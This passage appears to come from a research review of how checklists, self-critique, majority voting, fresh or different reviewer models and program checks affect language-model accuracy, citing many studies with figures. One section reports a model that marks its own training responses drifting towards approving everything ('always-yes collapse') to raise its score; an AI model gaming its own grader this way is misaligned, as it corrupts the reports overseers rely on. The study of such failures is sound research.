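Correlation also reduces how much the extra items help. If the errors of any two of *K* items have correlation *ρ*, the average of all *K* is about as steady as the average of *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) independent items. With a correlation of 0.5, eight items are worth only about 1.8 independent ones. So when a developer sees five objections to a draft, they may all be the same objection reworded.

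If the items were independent, requiring two failed items before revising would cut the share of sound answers wrongly flagged from 34 to 6 percent. But many wrong answers break only one requirement, and at the rates above, the review would flag fewer than a quarter of those. The rule also won't filter out false alarms that occur together on the same answer.

### Judging someone else's answer

In most research on checklists, a model judges text written by another model or a person. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways, varying their length and detail. GPT-4o and seven smaller models then used the checklists to choose the better response in 885 pairs and to score 250 responses from 1 to 5, repeating every evaluation ten times.

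One study compared three policies: no checklists, checklists for everything, and checklists only where a judge's verdicts had been inconsistent without one. When judges chose the better of two responses, the selective policy made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, and using no checklist was the worst policy for six of the eight judges. When judges scored single responses, the selective policy made no significant difference in any combination. No method of writing the checklists was best in every case, and GPT-4o chose between paired responses less accurately with checklists it had revised itself than with none.

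The difference between the tasks may have more to do with the human judgments than with the checklists. People agreed on more than 90 percent of the pairs, but their scores for single responses correlated at only 0.35 on the easy requests and 0.52 on the hard ones, which limits how closely any judge can match those scores.

Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist items one at a time to see which ones brought a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, closer to the human verdicts. Of the helpful items they read, 60 percent restated something important in the request and about 30 percent added something important that it hadn't mentioned. But the unhelpful items looked much the same, since more than 85 percent seemed usable and 77 percent of those matched criteria that people had written for the same task. The researchers suspect that people score inconsistently, but a weak judge that answered sensible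 questions wrongly would produce the same pattern.

Kawabata and Sugawara's *C2* (2026) tested checklists that a model writes to guide its own judging. Two models with about eight billion parameters chose between a polished but worse response and a plainer but better one. Most of their checklists hardly changed their confidence in the right choice. The researchers then had GPT-5 grade the checklists and compared the good ones with the bad ones on 300 examples.

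| Judge | No list | Random list | Good list | Poor list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

So the judges did use the lists, and a poor list was worse than none. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because GPT-5 graded each list on how well it separated the better response from the worse one. Results from four benchmarks are more convincing. With lists from a model four times as large, Tulu's average accuracy rose from 55 to 70 percent, whereas its own lists lowered it to 53. Qwen gained less, rising from 75 percent to 78 with the larger model's lists and 76 with its own.

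Models are much worse at spotting a broken requirement than at confirming one that is met. *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 5,335 requirements, about a quarter of which the responses under review had broken. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of reported cases that are real, up to a maximum of 1. Judging one requirement at a time, GPT-4.1 scored 0.60 to 0.80 on broken requirements, depending on the benchmark, and 0.88 to 0.93 on met ones. A reviewer that approved everything would have scored 0.83 to 0.90 on met requirements, so GPT-4.1's scores there are less impressive than they look.

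The same study had models judge requirements either one at a time or all in one pass. GPT-4.1 and the other models that don't reason at length did better judging them one at a time. DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and QwQ, which do reason at length, did slightly better judging them all in one pass, and Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well either way. Wen and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter critic to work through a list in one pass. Its F1 averaged 0.866 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.857 for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher on two of them.

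A shared list can also help when reviewers notice different things. Liu and colleagues estimate that one reviewer of a machine-learning paper raises about 6 percent of the issues that a large pool of reviewers would raise. A small committee's error is the variance among its possible verdicts plus the square of its bias. A list reduces the variance by directing everyone to the same issues, but it adds bias if those issues aren't the ones that matter.

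In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, a 100-item list cut a single reviewer's squared error from 0.82 to 0.21, and it took about ten reviewers without a list to do as well. The conference's official, human-written list reduced the error to 0.25. But Liu and colleagues restricted each reviewer without a list to one narrow topic, so a broad list was almost certain to help. They also measured error against those same reviewers' average view of a paper, which may not be correct.

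They then had 20 people rank sets of three papers. Participants put 48 percent of pairs in the wrong order without a checklist, about the same as guessing, and 22 percent with one. A model had already filled in the checklist, so participants saw its findings about each paper as well as the questions. The result supports giving human reviewers a model's notes, but it doesn't show that the questions alone would have helped.

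### Training on checklist scores

Developers can also use the scores to train a model. The model writes several responses, a judge scores each against a checklist, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's small model Command R7B this way, with a separate judge and checklists written by DeepSeek-R1. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 73.9 to 85 percent. A program scores IFEval without the judge, so the gain is strong evidence that the responses improved. With training on the program's scores, the model would have reached 88.9 percent.

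Wen and colleagues had similar success with their critic. A small Qwen model trained on the critic's scores improved from 76.1 to 81.9 percent on a test that a program also marks. It reached only 78.6 percent when a larger general-purpose model supplied the scores.

Dash and colleagues also varied who wrote the lists and who did the marking, in shorter training runs.

| List written by | Judge | IFEval score after training |
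|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Command R7B itself | 73.8% |
| Command R7B itself | GPT-OSS-20B | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-20B | 82.4% |
| The true requirements | GPT-OSS-20B | 85.9% |

The model learned nothing when it judged itself using a good list, and gained about one point when a better judge used lists the model had written. These are single runs of one small model, but they suggest that a good list can't make up for a reviewer that is unable to apply it.

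Results were worse when the judge was also learning. A model that marks its own responses can raise its score by writing better ones or by marking more generously. Command R7B's judgments drifted towards approving every item, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent after 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". They prevented it by mixing in examples with known answers and penalising generous marks on failed responses, which brought the score to 77 percent. A model that reviews a single draft may still approve its own mistakes, but its standards don't shift in this way.

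### Correcting one's own answer

LeVine and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a checklist with an ordinary request for criticism. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote short programs that called several documented tools, for example to plan a trip. One program was meant to book a hotel without a pool, but it passed "-pool" to a booking tool that had no such option. It would have run without an error message and booked the wrong hotel.

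The researchers kept the loop of critique and revision the same and varied what the reviewer received. One version used a fixed list of general points about using tools. In the task-specific version, the model wrote new items from the request and the tools' documentation. The researchers also tested methods without a revision loop.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| No review | 62% |
| Best of five attempts, by the model's own rating | 62% |
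| Free-form critique and revision | 64% |
| Best of five attempts, by a task-specific list | 69% |
| Running the program and revising after errors | 74% |
| Revision with a fixed list | 78% |
| Revision with a task-specific list | 86% |

Free-form critique produced a small average gain because two open-weight models gained 21 points each, while the other five lost between three and six. The task-specific checklist helped all seven. It also worked better than running the program, because many of the mistakes produced no error message. Using a different company's model as the reviewer made almost no difference (86.1 percent, compared with 85.2 when GPT-4.1 reviewed its own programs), so models weren't passing programs just because they had written them.

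This is the best evidence that a checklist can make self-review work, and it includes a comparison with extra attempts, which many studies lack. But the researchers wrote the fixed list knowing what usually goes wrong in such programs, and they didn't give the free-form critic that information. The result may therefore owe more to telling the reviewer where to look than to asking yes-or-no questions. A fairer test of the format would give the free-form critic the same advice in a paragraph.

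The gains were largest on tasks where one tool's output had to fit another's input. The checklist made no real difference on a second benchmark, where most tasks took a single step.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested self-review on 1,000 difficult questions in fields from law to mathematics. Each question has its own checklist, with about ten items on average, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to improve its own answers without the checklist, its pass rate rose only from 29.5 to 31.3 percent over five rounds. When it was given the checklist, the rate reached 75.8 percent. Llama-3.1-70B stayed below 5 percent without the checklist and reached 48 percent with it.

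Lee and colleagues conclude that models can fix faults but struggle to find them. That is probably right, but the size of the gain is misleading because the models revised their work using the same items the benchmark used to mark it. Most of those items came from reference answers.

When the researchers showed models the failed items from only half of the list, the models fixed those faults and mostly left the others alone. Incomplete lists are therefore risky in practice, because a model may treat the items it has as the whole job.

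### Requirements and facts

These results make more sense if we sort the items by what the reviewer needs to answer them. The reviewer can check whether a program uses the tool names in the documentation, or whether an essay addresses all three parts of a question, by comparing two texts. But to check a date, the reviewer needs to know the right one. If the model had the date wrong when it wrote the draft, it will probably still have it wrong when it reaches the item "Are all the dates correct?"

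One method that Furuhashi and colleagues tested avoids this problem by putting the expected answer in the item, for example by asking whether the response gives Mount Everest's height as 8,849 metres. The reviewer then only has to compare two numbers. But someone has to supply the correct answer, which in RefineBench came from the reference answers. If the model writes the item itself and has the height wrong, the reviewer will reject the correct height and accept the wrong one.

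LeVine and colleagues replaced the names of the tools' inputs in the documentation with meaningless ones and tested GPT-4o again. Its success rate was 60 percent without review and 42 percent with the checklist. The checklist included the false names as requirements, and the model rewrote working programs to satisfy them. In another test, they cut three quarters of each tool's description, which left the reviewer with less to check. Success rates fell with or without the checklist, but using it still added about 20 percentage points.

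In the bookshop case, any careful reader can check whether the answer uses every figure in the question. An item such as "Did the new layout cause the fall?" only repeats the original question. A checklist of such items would add false alarms but no information.

A program can check some requirements without a language model, such as the number of words or bullet points, which models often miscount. Wen and colleagues used short scripts to correct the length judgments in their critic's training data, and the critic's average F1 on one benchmark was 0.895 with this step and 0.825 without it. But such checks have to cover enough of the task. When LeVine and colleagues replaced their reviewer with a program that checked only the form of each tool call, the results were worse than with no review.

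### Diagnostic checklists in medicine

Medical researchers have tested checklists that supply knowledge, such as diagnoses to consider or features to look for. They have also tested checklists of biases, which remind doctors not to settle on a diagnosis too early or overlook conflicting evidence.

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 90 advanced medical students to four groups and gave them six simulated patients. One group had to write down every diagnosis they considered. Two others had the same instruction plus a list of 17 possible causes of the patient's main complaint, which contained the correct diagnosis in half the cases. Students with a list that included the correct diagnosis were right about three quarters of the time, versus about half the time in the control group. They did slightly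 worse than the control group when the list omitted it, though that difference could easily be chance. As with the half-revealed lists in RefineBench, the benefit depended on whether the list included what the reviewer had missed.

*Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment closer to self-review. Sixteen people interpreted 12 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and then checked their own readings. They used a list of key features for a random half of the recordings, and for the rest were only given a general instruction to think analytically. They corrected more errors with the list, and eye tracking showed that they examined the key features more closely. The result is encouraging for content lists, but the trial was very small.

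The evidence for lists of biases is weaker. Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning taught final-year medical students a mnemonic intended to prevent errors in thinking (*Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, 2017). Two weeks later, the trained students' overall scores on a test of clinical judgment did not differ significantly from those of untrained students. The 88 students were not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed from the start.

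Content lists don't always work either. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, found four studies of checklists. Two in cardiology reported more accurate diagnoses, while a list of symptoms did no better than usual care. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, paediatricians used a short list to look for ECG abnormalities linked to sudden cardiac death, but it did not significantly improve their detection or their decisions about whom to refer to a specialist. The researchers suggest that a list can keep an expert from forgetting a step but can't replace missing expertise. They also warn that concentrating on the listed features can produce false positives.

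These trials don't directly compare content lists with lists of biases, so the evidence that content lists work better is only suggestive. Their advantage may also be smaller for models. A strong model can probably name most of the 17 possible causes without help, so a list would mainly remind it to consider them. An item such as "Have I settled on this diagnosis too soon?" helps even less, because the reviewer must already know the diagnosis is doubtful to answer yes.

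## New information, fresh reviewers and averaging

The diagnostic checklists helped medical students mainly when they listed the disease a student had missed. A longer critique can't do that if the model has no new information. A developer with extra tokens can instead correct the probabilities a model gives, combine several answers, give the draft to a different reviewer, or check it against something outside the model. Correcting probabilities and combining answers add no facts, but they improved the British analysts' accuracy far more than ACH did.

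### Correcting and averaging probabilities

Mandel and colleagues made two statistical corrections after the analysts had finished. The first dealt with the inflated totals by replacing each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes with the closest four numbers that add up to 1.

Suppose an analyst answers .2, .3, .4 and .3. The total is 1.2, so there is an excess of .2. Taking a quarter of the excess from each number gives .15, .25, .35 and .25. These are the closest in the sense that they minimise the square root of the summed squared changes, here √(4 × .05²) = .10. That distance also measures how inconsistent the analyst was. (If the subtraction would push a number below zero, the calculation needs another step.)

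This correction cut the mean absolute error from 0.23 to 0.15 (35 percent). Dividing each number by the total, an even simpler method, would have cut it to 0.13. Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts cut the error to 0.09 (61 percent below the original).

Averaging random numbers reduces their error in much the same way. The table's last figure for random numbers is the error of answering 25 percent for every tribe, which is the value that the average of many random sets approaches.

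| Source of the probabilities | As given | Corrected to add up to 1 | Corrected and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Random numbers | 0.33 | 0.21 | about 0.13 |

Mandel and colleagues therefore caution that most of the gain from averaging came from cancelling noise and isn't evidence of a wise crowd. The analysts' final error was also 0.09, about what anyone could have achieved by copying the tribes' shares of the population.

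The better evidence that the analysts knew something is that their averaged answers ranked the tribes more accurately as the groups grew, while averaged random numbers did not. Most of the reduction in error came from the first three analysts. Weighting the more consistent analysts more heavily didn't help, even though the formula gave anyone who answered 50 percent to every question only 8 percent of a full vote. All these results come from one problem with one set of correct answers, so the percentages may not carry over to other problems.

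The same analysts were much more consistent when they judged only two options. The probabilities they gave for the prisoner coming from a friendly tribe and from a hostile one added up to between 95 and 98 percent on average. The excess appeared when they judged four possibilities separately. A developer who asks a model for the probabilities of several explanations can check the total with one line of code. PaLM 2's forecasts for events and their opposites would have failed that check.

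Mandel and colleagues also point to a classified prediction market for American analysts, which Stastny and Lehner studied in 2018. Its forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from ordinary analysis on the same questions. Participants could see the pooled estimate as they worked, so averaging may not fully explain the difference.

### What independent errors are worth

Averaging and voting cancel errors only to the extent that the errors differ. Suppose three reviewers are each right 70 percent of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability .7³, or 34.3 percent. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × .7² × .3, or 44.1 percent. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. If the reviewers always agree, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

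*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, gives a formula for reviewers whose errors are partly correlated. It assumes that the reviewers are equally accurate and that their shared accuracy varies from question to question. With an error correlation of 0.39, a majority vote of three reviewers who are each right 70 percent of the time would be right only about 72 percent of the time.

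That correlation is realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula given earlier for overlapping checklist items, nine such judges are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent.

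The best single judge scored 71.8 percent, and on two other sets of questions it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen. But grouping the sentences by how much people disagreed explained only 7 percent of the shortfall.

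Choosing models from different companies only partly avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

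A vote can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. The paper treats the gap as knowledge the group has but can't use, because at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because on questions with four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

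*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and called the models a single oracle with noise. This is weak evidence that the models share mistakes, because Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome. Any two forecasters face the same outcomes, which alone makes their errors correlate. Two people who picked probabilities at random would have an error correlation of 0.75 if half the questions resolved Yes. Spiro contrasts the models' correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters, but those figures come from other research and may not be comparable.

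### Buying more answers instead of a critique

Voting among several answers from one model uses tokens better than self-review does, at least for small models doing mathematics, even though those answers are about the least independent votes available. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested seven methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. Mirzaei counted every token a method generated, including its critiques, and compared the result with a vote among as many fresh answers as could be generated with the same number of tokens.

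None of the 36 comparisons significantly favoured the more elaborate method. Ten significantly favoured the vote, and in all ten the model had inspected its own output. Self-review did worse here because it made no net difference to scores, while the vote raised them. Self-Refine, with three rounds of critique, used about five or six times as many tokens as a single answer, yet scored exactly the same in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. On the harder benchmark, for example, the 7B model scored 66.7 percent with or without the critiques, while a vote using as many tokens as Self-Refine scored 73.0 percent.

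Mirzaei also held the answers fixed. The model wrote eight answers, and then either the model picked the best one or a program counted which was most common.

| Model | Benchmark | Model picks | Program counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B | GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B | GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

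Counting was clearly better for the two smaller models, but the differences at 7B could easily be chance. This experiment can't rule out that a much stronger model would pick better than a count.

Reflexion, one of the seven methods, prompts the model to check whether its answer is correct and retries only if the output is "no". The smallest model output "yes" for all 300 questions, so the review never ran. When a model's output determines whether a review runs, developers can detect this problem by logging how often it runs.

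Some evidence, however, favors refinement over voting. *CoRefine* (2026) uses a model's confidence to decide whether to revise again or stop. On most of its benchmarks, it matched or beat a vote among 20 answers while using between half and a twelfth of the tokens. With DeepSeek-8B on one hard mathematics competition, it scored 11.7 points higher than the vote with nearly the same number of tokens. So refinement can beat voting when there is a good signal for which answers to revise. *Think More or Read More?* (2026), which did not use such a signal, found that refinement helped mainly models of middling ability and that the gains were small for the number of tokens used.

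How a researcher counts tokens can change the comparison. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a verifier that checks the steps of a mathematical answer and either certifies it or declines. The verifier generated about 45,000 tokens per problem and read another 72,000. That is enough for eight fresh answers if only generated tokens count, or 19 if both count. When all eight answers had to agree, 29 of the 35 accepted answers were right (83 percent). The verifier was right on 92 of 105 across three runs (88 percent). The difference amounts to fewer than two answers out of 35, so it is weak evidence about which method is better.

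Voting has a more basic limit. It favors whichever answer the model gives most often, even when that answer is wrong. If a model gets a certain type of yes-or-no question right only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote among three independent answers is right about 35 percent of the time. If it overlooks the previous January every time it reads the bookshop question, twenty fresh answers will all contain the same mistake. To count votes, a program also has to recognize which answers match, which is easy for numbers but hard for pages of advice.

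### A fresh session or a different model

A reviewer that can still see the conversation in which it wrote a draft may be inclined to defend the draft. Starting a new session is an easy way to remove that conversation. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that this made reviews significantly better, but the advantage mostly disappeared when Song reanalyzed the data.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. Reviews in the original session had an F1 score of 27.1 percent and reviews in a fresh session 28.6 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The original report gave 24.6 percent for the original session. Song later dropped one of the three original-session runs because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created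 the files, so nobody could confirm that a model had produced them.

A second review in the same session scored 21.7 percent, significantly below a review in a fresh session. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), from the same series, found that further rounds didn't help even when each took place in a new session. A developer can reasonably use a fresh session for a review, since it takes little effort, but shouldn't expect much from that change alone.

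Song then tested models from other companies. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3 percent, which was not significantly better than Claude's score in a fresh session. But the two models found partly different errors. In one run each, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of these, so together they found 85, or 56.7 percent. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent.

Some of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Claude's three runs varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the result depends on which runs are paired. Song matched the number of reviews but not the amount of computation. Song also scored the pairs only on errors found, although every extra reviewer adds false alarms. For both models, most objections matched no planted error, though some of these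 may have been real faults.

A different model also has gaps in its knowledge, and about 9 percent of the outside reviewers' unmatched objections seemed to reflect them. In most of these, the reviewer wrongly said that a feature or tool didn't exist.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, with 37 models and nine benchmarks. A solver model keeps attempting a problem until a verifier model accepts its answer. The verifier's gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's original accuracy. Suppose a solver is right 60 percent of the time, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. Of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 right and 12 wrong, so about 82 percent of the accepted answers are right and the gain is about 22 points. The measure doesn't account for the computation used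 by the verifier and the rejected attempts.

Gains were largest when the solver and verifier came from different model families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. The verifier accepted wrong solutions more often when its own solutions resembled the solver's. Models trained to reason at length gained least from checking themselves, and they had often already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Part of the advantage across families may come from differences in ability, since many of the solvers that a strong verifier checks from other families are weaker models.

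Verifiers helped more with logic and mathematics than with factual questions. A second model's knowledge matters less when the reviewer only has to compare two texts, which may be why using a model from another company as the reviewer made so little difference in LeVine and colleagues' tests.

### Checks from outside the model

Unlike a vote, an outside check can identify a single right answer among many wrong ones. If a model solves a programming problem 30 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, four attempts will include at least one success 76 percent of the time. A good set of tests will find a correct solution that a vote would usually miss.

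Test results may be more useful for choosing among a model's answers than as advice to the model. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) tested three very small code models on 290 cases in which a model had already failed eight times. He gave the models four more attempts under each of several conditions. A case counted as solved only if a program passed both the visible tests and a hidden set.

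| What the model saw besides the problem | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Its failed program and facts from running the tests | 26 |

The models did much worse when they saw the failed program than when they started again. Adding the test results helped far more than adding the generic bullet points, a placebo with the same layout, so the content of the results seems to have mattered. But the test results only made up for the harm of seeing the failed program, and the models did just as well from a blank page. In a small second sample, the placebo helped more than the test results, so the comparison needs repeating. Larger models may use test results better, since those in LeVine and colleagues' experiment gained from revising after errors.

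The improvement can be large when a program also makes the final decision. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) tried to produce reading passages at a set level of difficulty. A single prompt hit the target 21 to 32 percent of the time, depending on the model. The success rate was 92.5 to 98.8 percent with a loop in which ordinary code measured each draft and accepted an edit only if it moved the passage closer to the target. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the single prompts wrote passages from scratch and the loop edited existing ones.

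Zhou and colleagues warn that the loop targeted the same formula used to score it, so the result shows that it can control the formula's score, not how hard people find the text. Their safeguard against losing content also has gaps. It measures how many of the original's names, numbers and keywords survive, weights them 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and requires a score of 0.72 for most edits. A passage that kept all its names and keywords but lost three quarters of its numbers would score 0.74 and pass. A passage that changed "sales rose by 20 percent" to "sales fell by 20 percent" would also pass.

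Every outside check has gaps of this kind. A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the last, but not that the formal statement expresses what the user wanted to know. The bookshop owner could learn from a search how other shops fared in January, if the model finds a reliable page and a comparable shop. Tests that a model writes for its own code are a particular problem. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that they are noisy and tend to contain the same mistakes as the code.

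Faulty checks can also do damage. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes research by Mao and colleagues in which AI agents spoiled work already verified as correct when someone told them it was faulty. This happened on six kinds of task. A test that wrongly fails a good program may therefore be worse than no test.

### When the feedback is right and the revision still fails

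Correct feedback helps only if the model acts on it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the right answers and had it advise other models without revealing the answers. Those models had up to ten tries. On AIME problems, even the best models finished 15 to 25 percent below the level they could have reached by using all the good advice.

Better advice helped. Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73 percent of the AIME problems when given a full explanation of its mistakes, compared with 47 percent when told only that its answer was wrong. But most of the failures that remained after ten tries occurred because models did not follow clear and accurate advice. On multiple-choice questions, they often returned to the same one or two options instead of trying the others.

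The strongest 2026 models have almost overcome this problem on simple, checkable requirements. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models tasks such as writing an exact number of words while keeping certain phrases. After each draft, a program listed everything still wrong, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

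Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 76 percent of the time and the much larger Qwen3 32B only 56 percent, so size alone doesn't explain the range. The quality of the first draft doesn't explain it either, since Llama kept a lead of at least 42 points over three other small models when they started from the same text. Some models barely responded to the feedback. When the program's requests ranged from ten words fewer to twenty more, Qwen3 30B's typical edit left the word count unchanged.

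Models that failed usually got stuck, and on the word-count tasks 85 percent of failed runs repeated an earlier draft exactly. When two small models began to repeat themselves, the researchers cleared the conversation except for the task, the current draft and the latest feedback. The models became 42 and 49 points more likely to write something new on the next try, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points. A program can detect a repeated draft, and a fresh attempt or a different model may then be a better use of tokens than another round of the same feedback.

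The feedback in these tasks is easier to act on than most criticism. "Add twelve words" specifies the change, but after "your second step is wrong" a model still has to work out the right step. The best models' near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that they would follow every good objection to an argument.

### Whether structure adds anything to new information

İşcan's placebo suggests that the form of feedback does little without the content. An earlier experiment in the same series suggests the same. A model given a detailed procedure for trying to refute its own program did no better than when given only the procedure's headings.

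Structure can still help a reviewer look for errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) split solutions into parts and had a model propose possible errors, then check each one. The paper compared this method with a vote among repeated verdicts on the whole solution, capping one kind of mistake at the same rate for both. At every token budget shown, the structured method made no more of the other kind of mistake than the vote did, and usually fewer. This is the clearest evidence here that structured steps can be worth the tokens they use. The comparison probably overstates the advantage somewhat, because the researchers chose the best settings for each budget after seeing the results, and the structured method had two settings to adjust while the vote had one.

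LeVine and colleagues' task-specific checklist also worked better than running the programs, because it caught mistakes that produced no error message. Structured critique and outside checks may therefore find different faults, in which case using both would be better than using either alone.

Testing this properly would mean comparing a plain request to check the answer with a structured one, each with and without the new information. Suppose the bookshop owner had never mentioned the previous January's sales, and a program looked them up. Given those figures, the model may need no instruction beyond "check your answer", whereas without them even a good checklist could only prompt it to ask for them. İşcan's trial comes closest to such a test, but it used tiny models and compared kinds of feedback, not plain and structured ways of using feedback.

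## Where people and models differ as reviewers of their own work

People designed most critique protocols for other people, who get tired, remember their drafts and worry about annoying their colleagues. Models differ in all three respects, and developers can also retrain them. But a small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does, and its critique may have little to do with how it reached its answer. These differences affect how well a trial on analysts or students predicts what a model will do.

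### Stamina, memory and social cost

Models should be more likely than people to complete every step of a protocol, because a program can send a model one step at a time and wait for each reply before sending the next. Only about a third of the law students who learned ACH said they had used the matrix, and only five of the 25 British analysts followed its scoring rule.

Models don't tire as people do, but they can still skip the review. *Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's output. After each model had solved problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the researchers told it to criticise every step of its solution and conclude "right" or "wrong". The 7B model never produced a usable critique, and the 32B model did so only 8.5 percent of the time. Accuracy rose only from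 57.1 to 58.7 percent for the smaller model and from 72.1 to 72.9 percent for the larger. Other models follow such instructions much better, as LeVine and colleagues found with their checklists, but a developer should confirm that the review took place before deciding whether it works.

Models should also have an advantage over people, who can't forget a draft at will, because a developer can open a new session in which the model has no memory of writing it. The benefit was small when Song tested this, presumably because a model in a new session still has the same gaps in its knowledge.

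Because a model faces no social consequences for disagreeing, it can play devil's advocate without the friction that Waddell and colleagues found in human groups. For the same reason, techniques such as the premortem should help a model less than a committee, since they help people partly by making it acceptable to voice a doubt.

### Training a model to criticise itself

Training people has had mixed results. The Good Judgment Project's tutorial improved forecasts by 6 to 11 percent, while half a day of ACH training did not measurably improve the British analysts' accuracy. A developer can train a model on hundreds of worked critiques, and every copy of the model then has whatever skill it learned.

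Xu and colleagues tried this after finding that a prompt alone did little. They used two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, to build most of their 1,730 training examples. These models answered mathematics problems, then critiqued each answer after being told whether it was correct. Each critique contained an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. If the answer was wrong, a large model used the critique to try again, and the researchers kept the example only if the second answer was right. They mixed in ordinary solved problems so that the small models would not lose the ability to answer directly.

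Once trained, the small model writes a draft as usual. A program discards the long reasoning and keeps only the solution summary, which the model then criticises. If its verdict is "correct", the loop stops. Otherwise the model tries again, for up to three rounds for the 7B model and one for the 32B model.

The table compares the result with the original models, having the model think again without further training, and training on the same problems without critiques. The averages cover four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

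| Version | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, GPQA | 7B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, GPQA | 32B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.7% | 20.7% | 51.1% | 72.1% | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Thinking again, no training | 58.7% | 26.3% | 53.7% | 72.9% | 63.6% | 68.9% |
| Trained without critiques | 57.1% | 24.2% | 53.9% | 74.6% | 64.1% | 71.6% |
| Trained to criticise | 66.4% | 44.4% | 61.9% | 79.8% | 66.3% | 75.4% |

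Training on critiques clearly helped. (The abstract says it raised AIME scores "from 4.4% to 18.2%", but those figures are a garbled version of the gains. On AIME 2025 the two models gained 4.4 and 14.2 points.)

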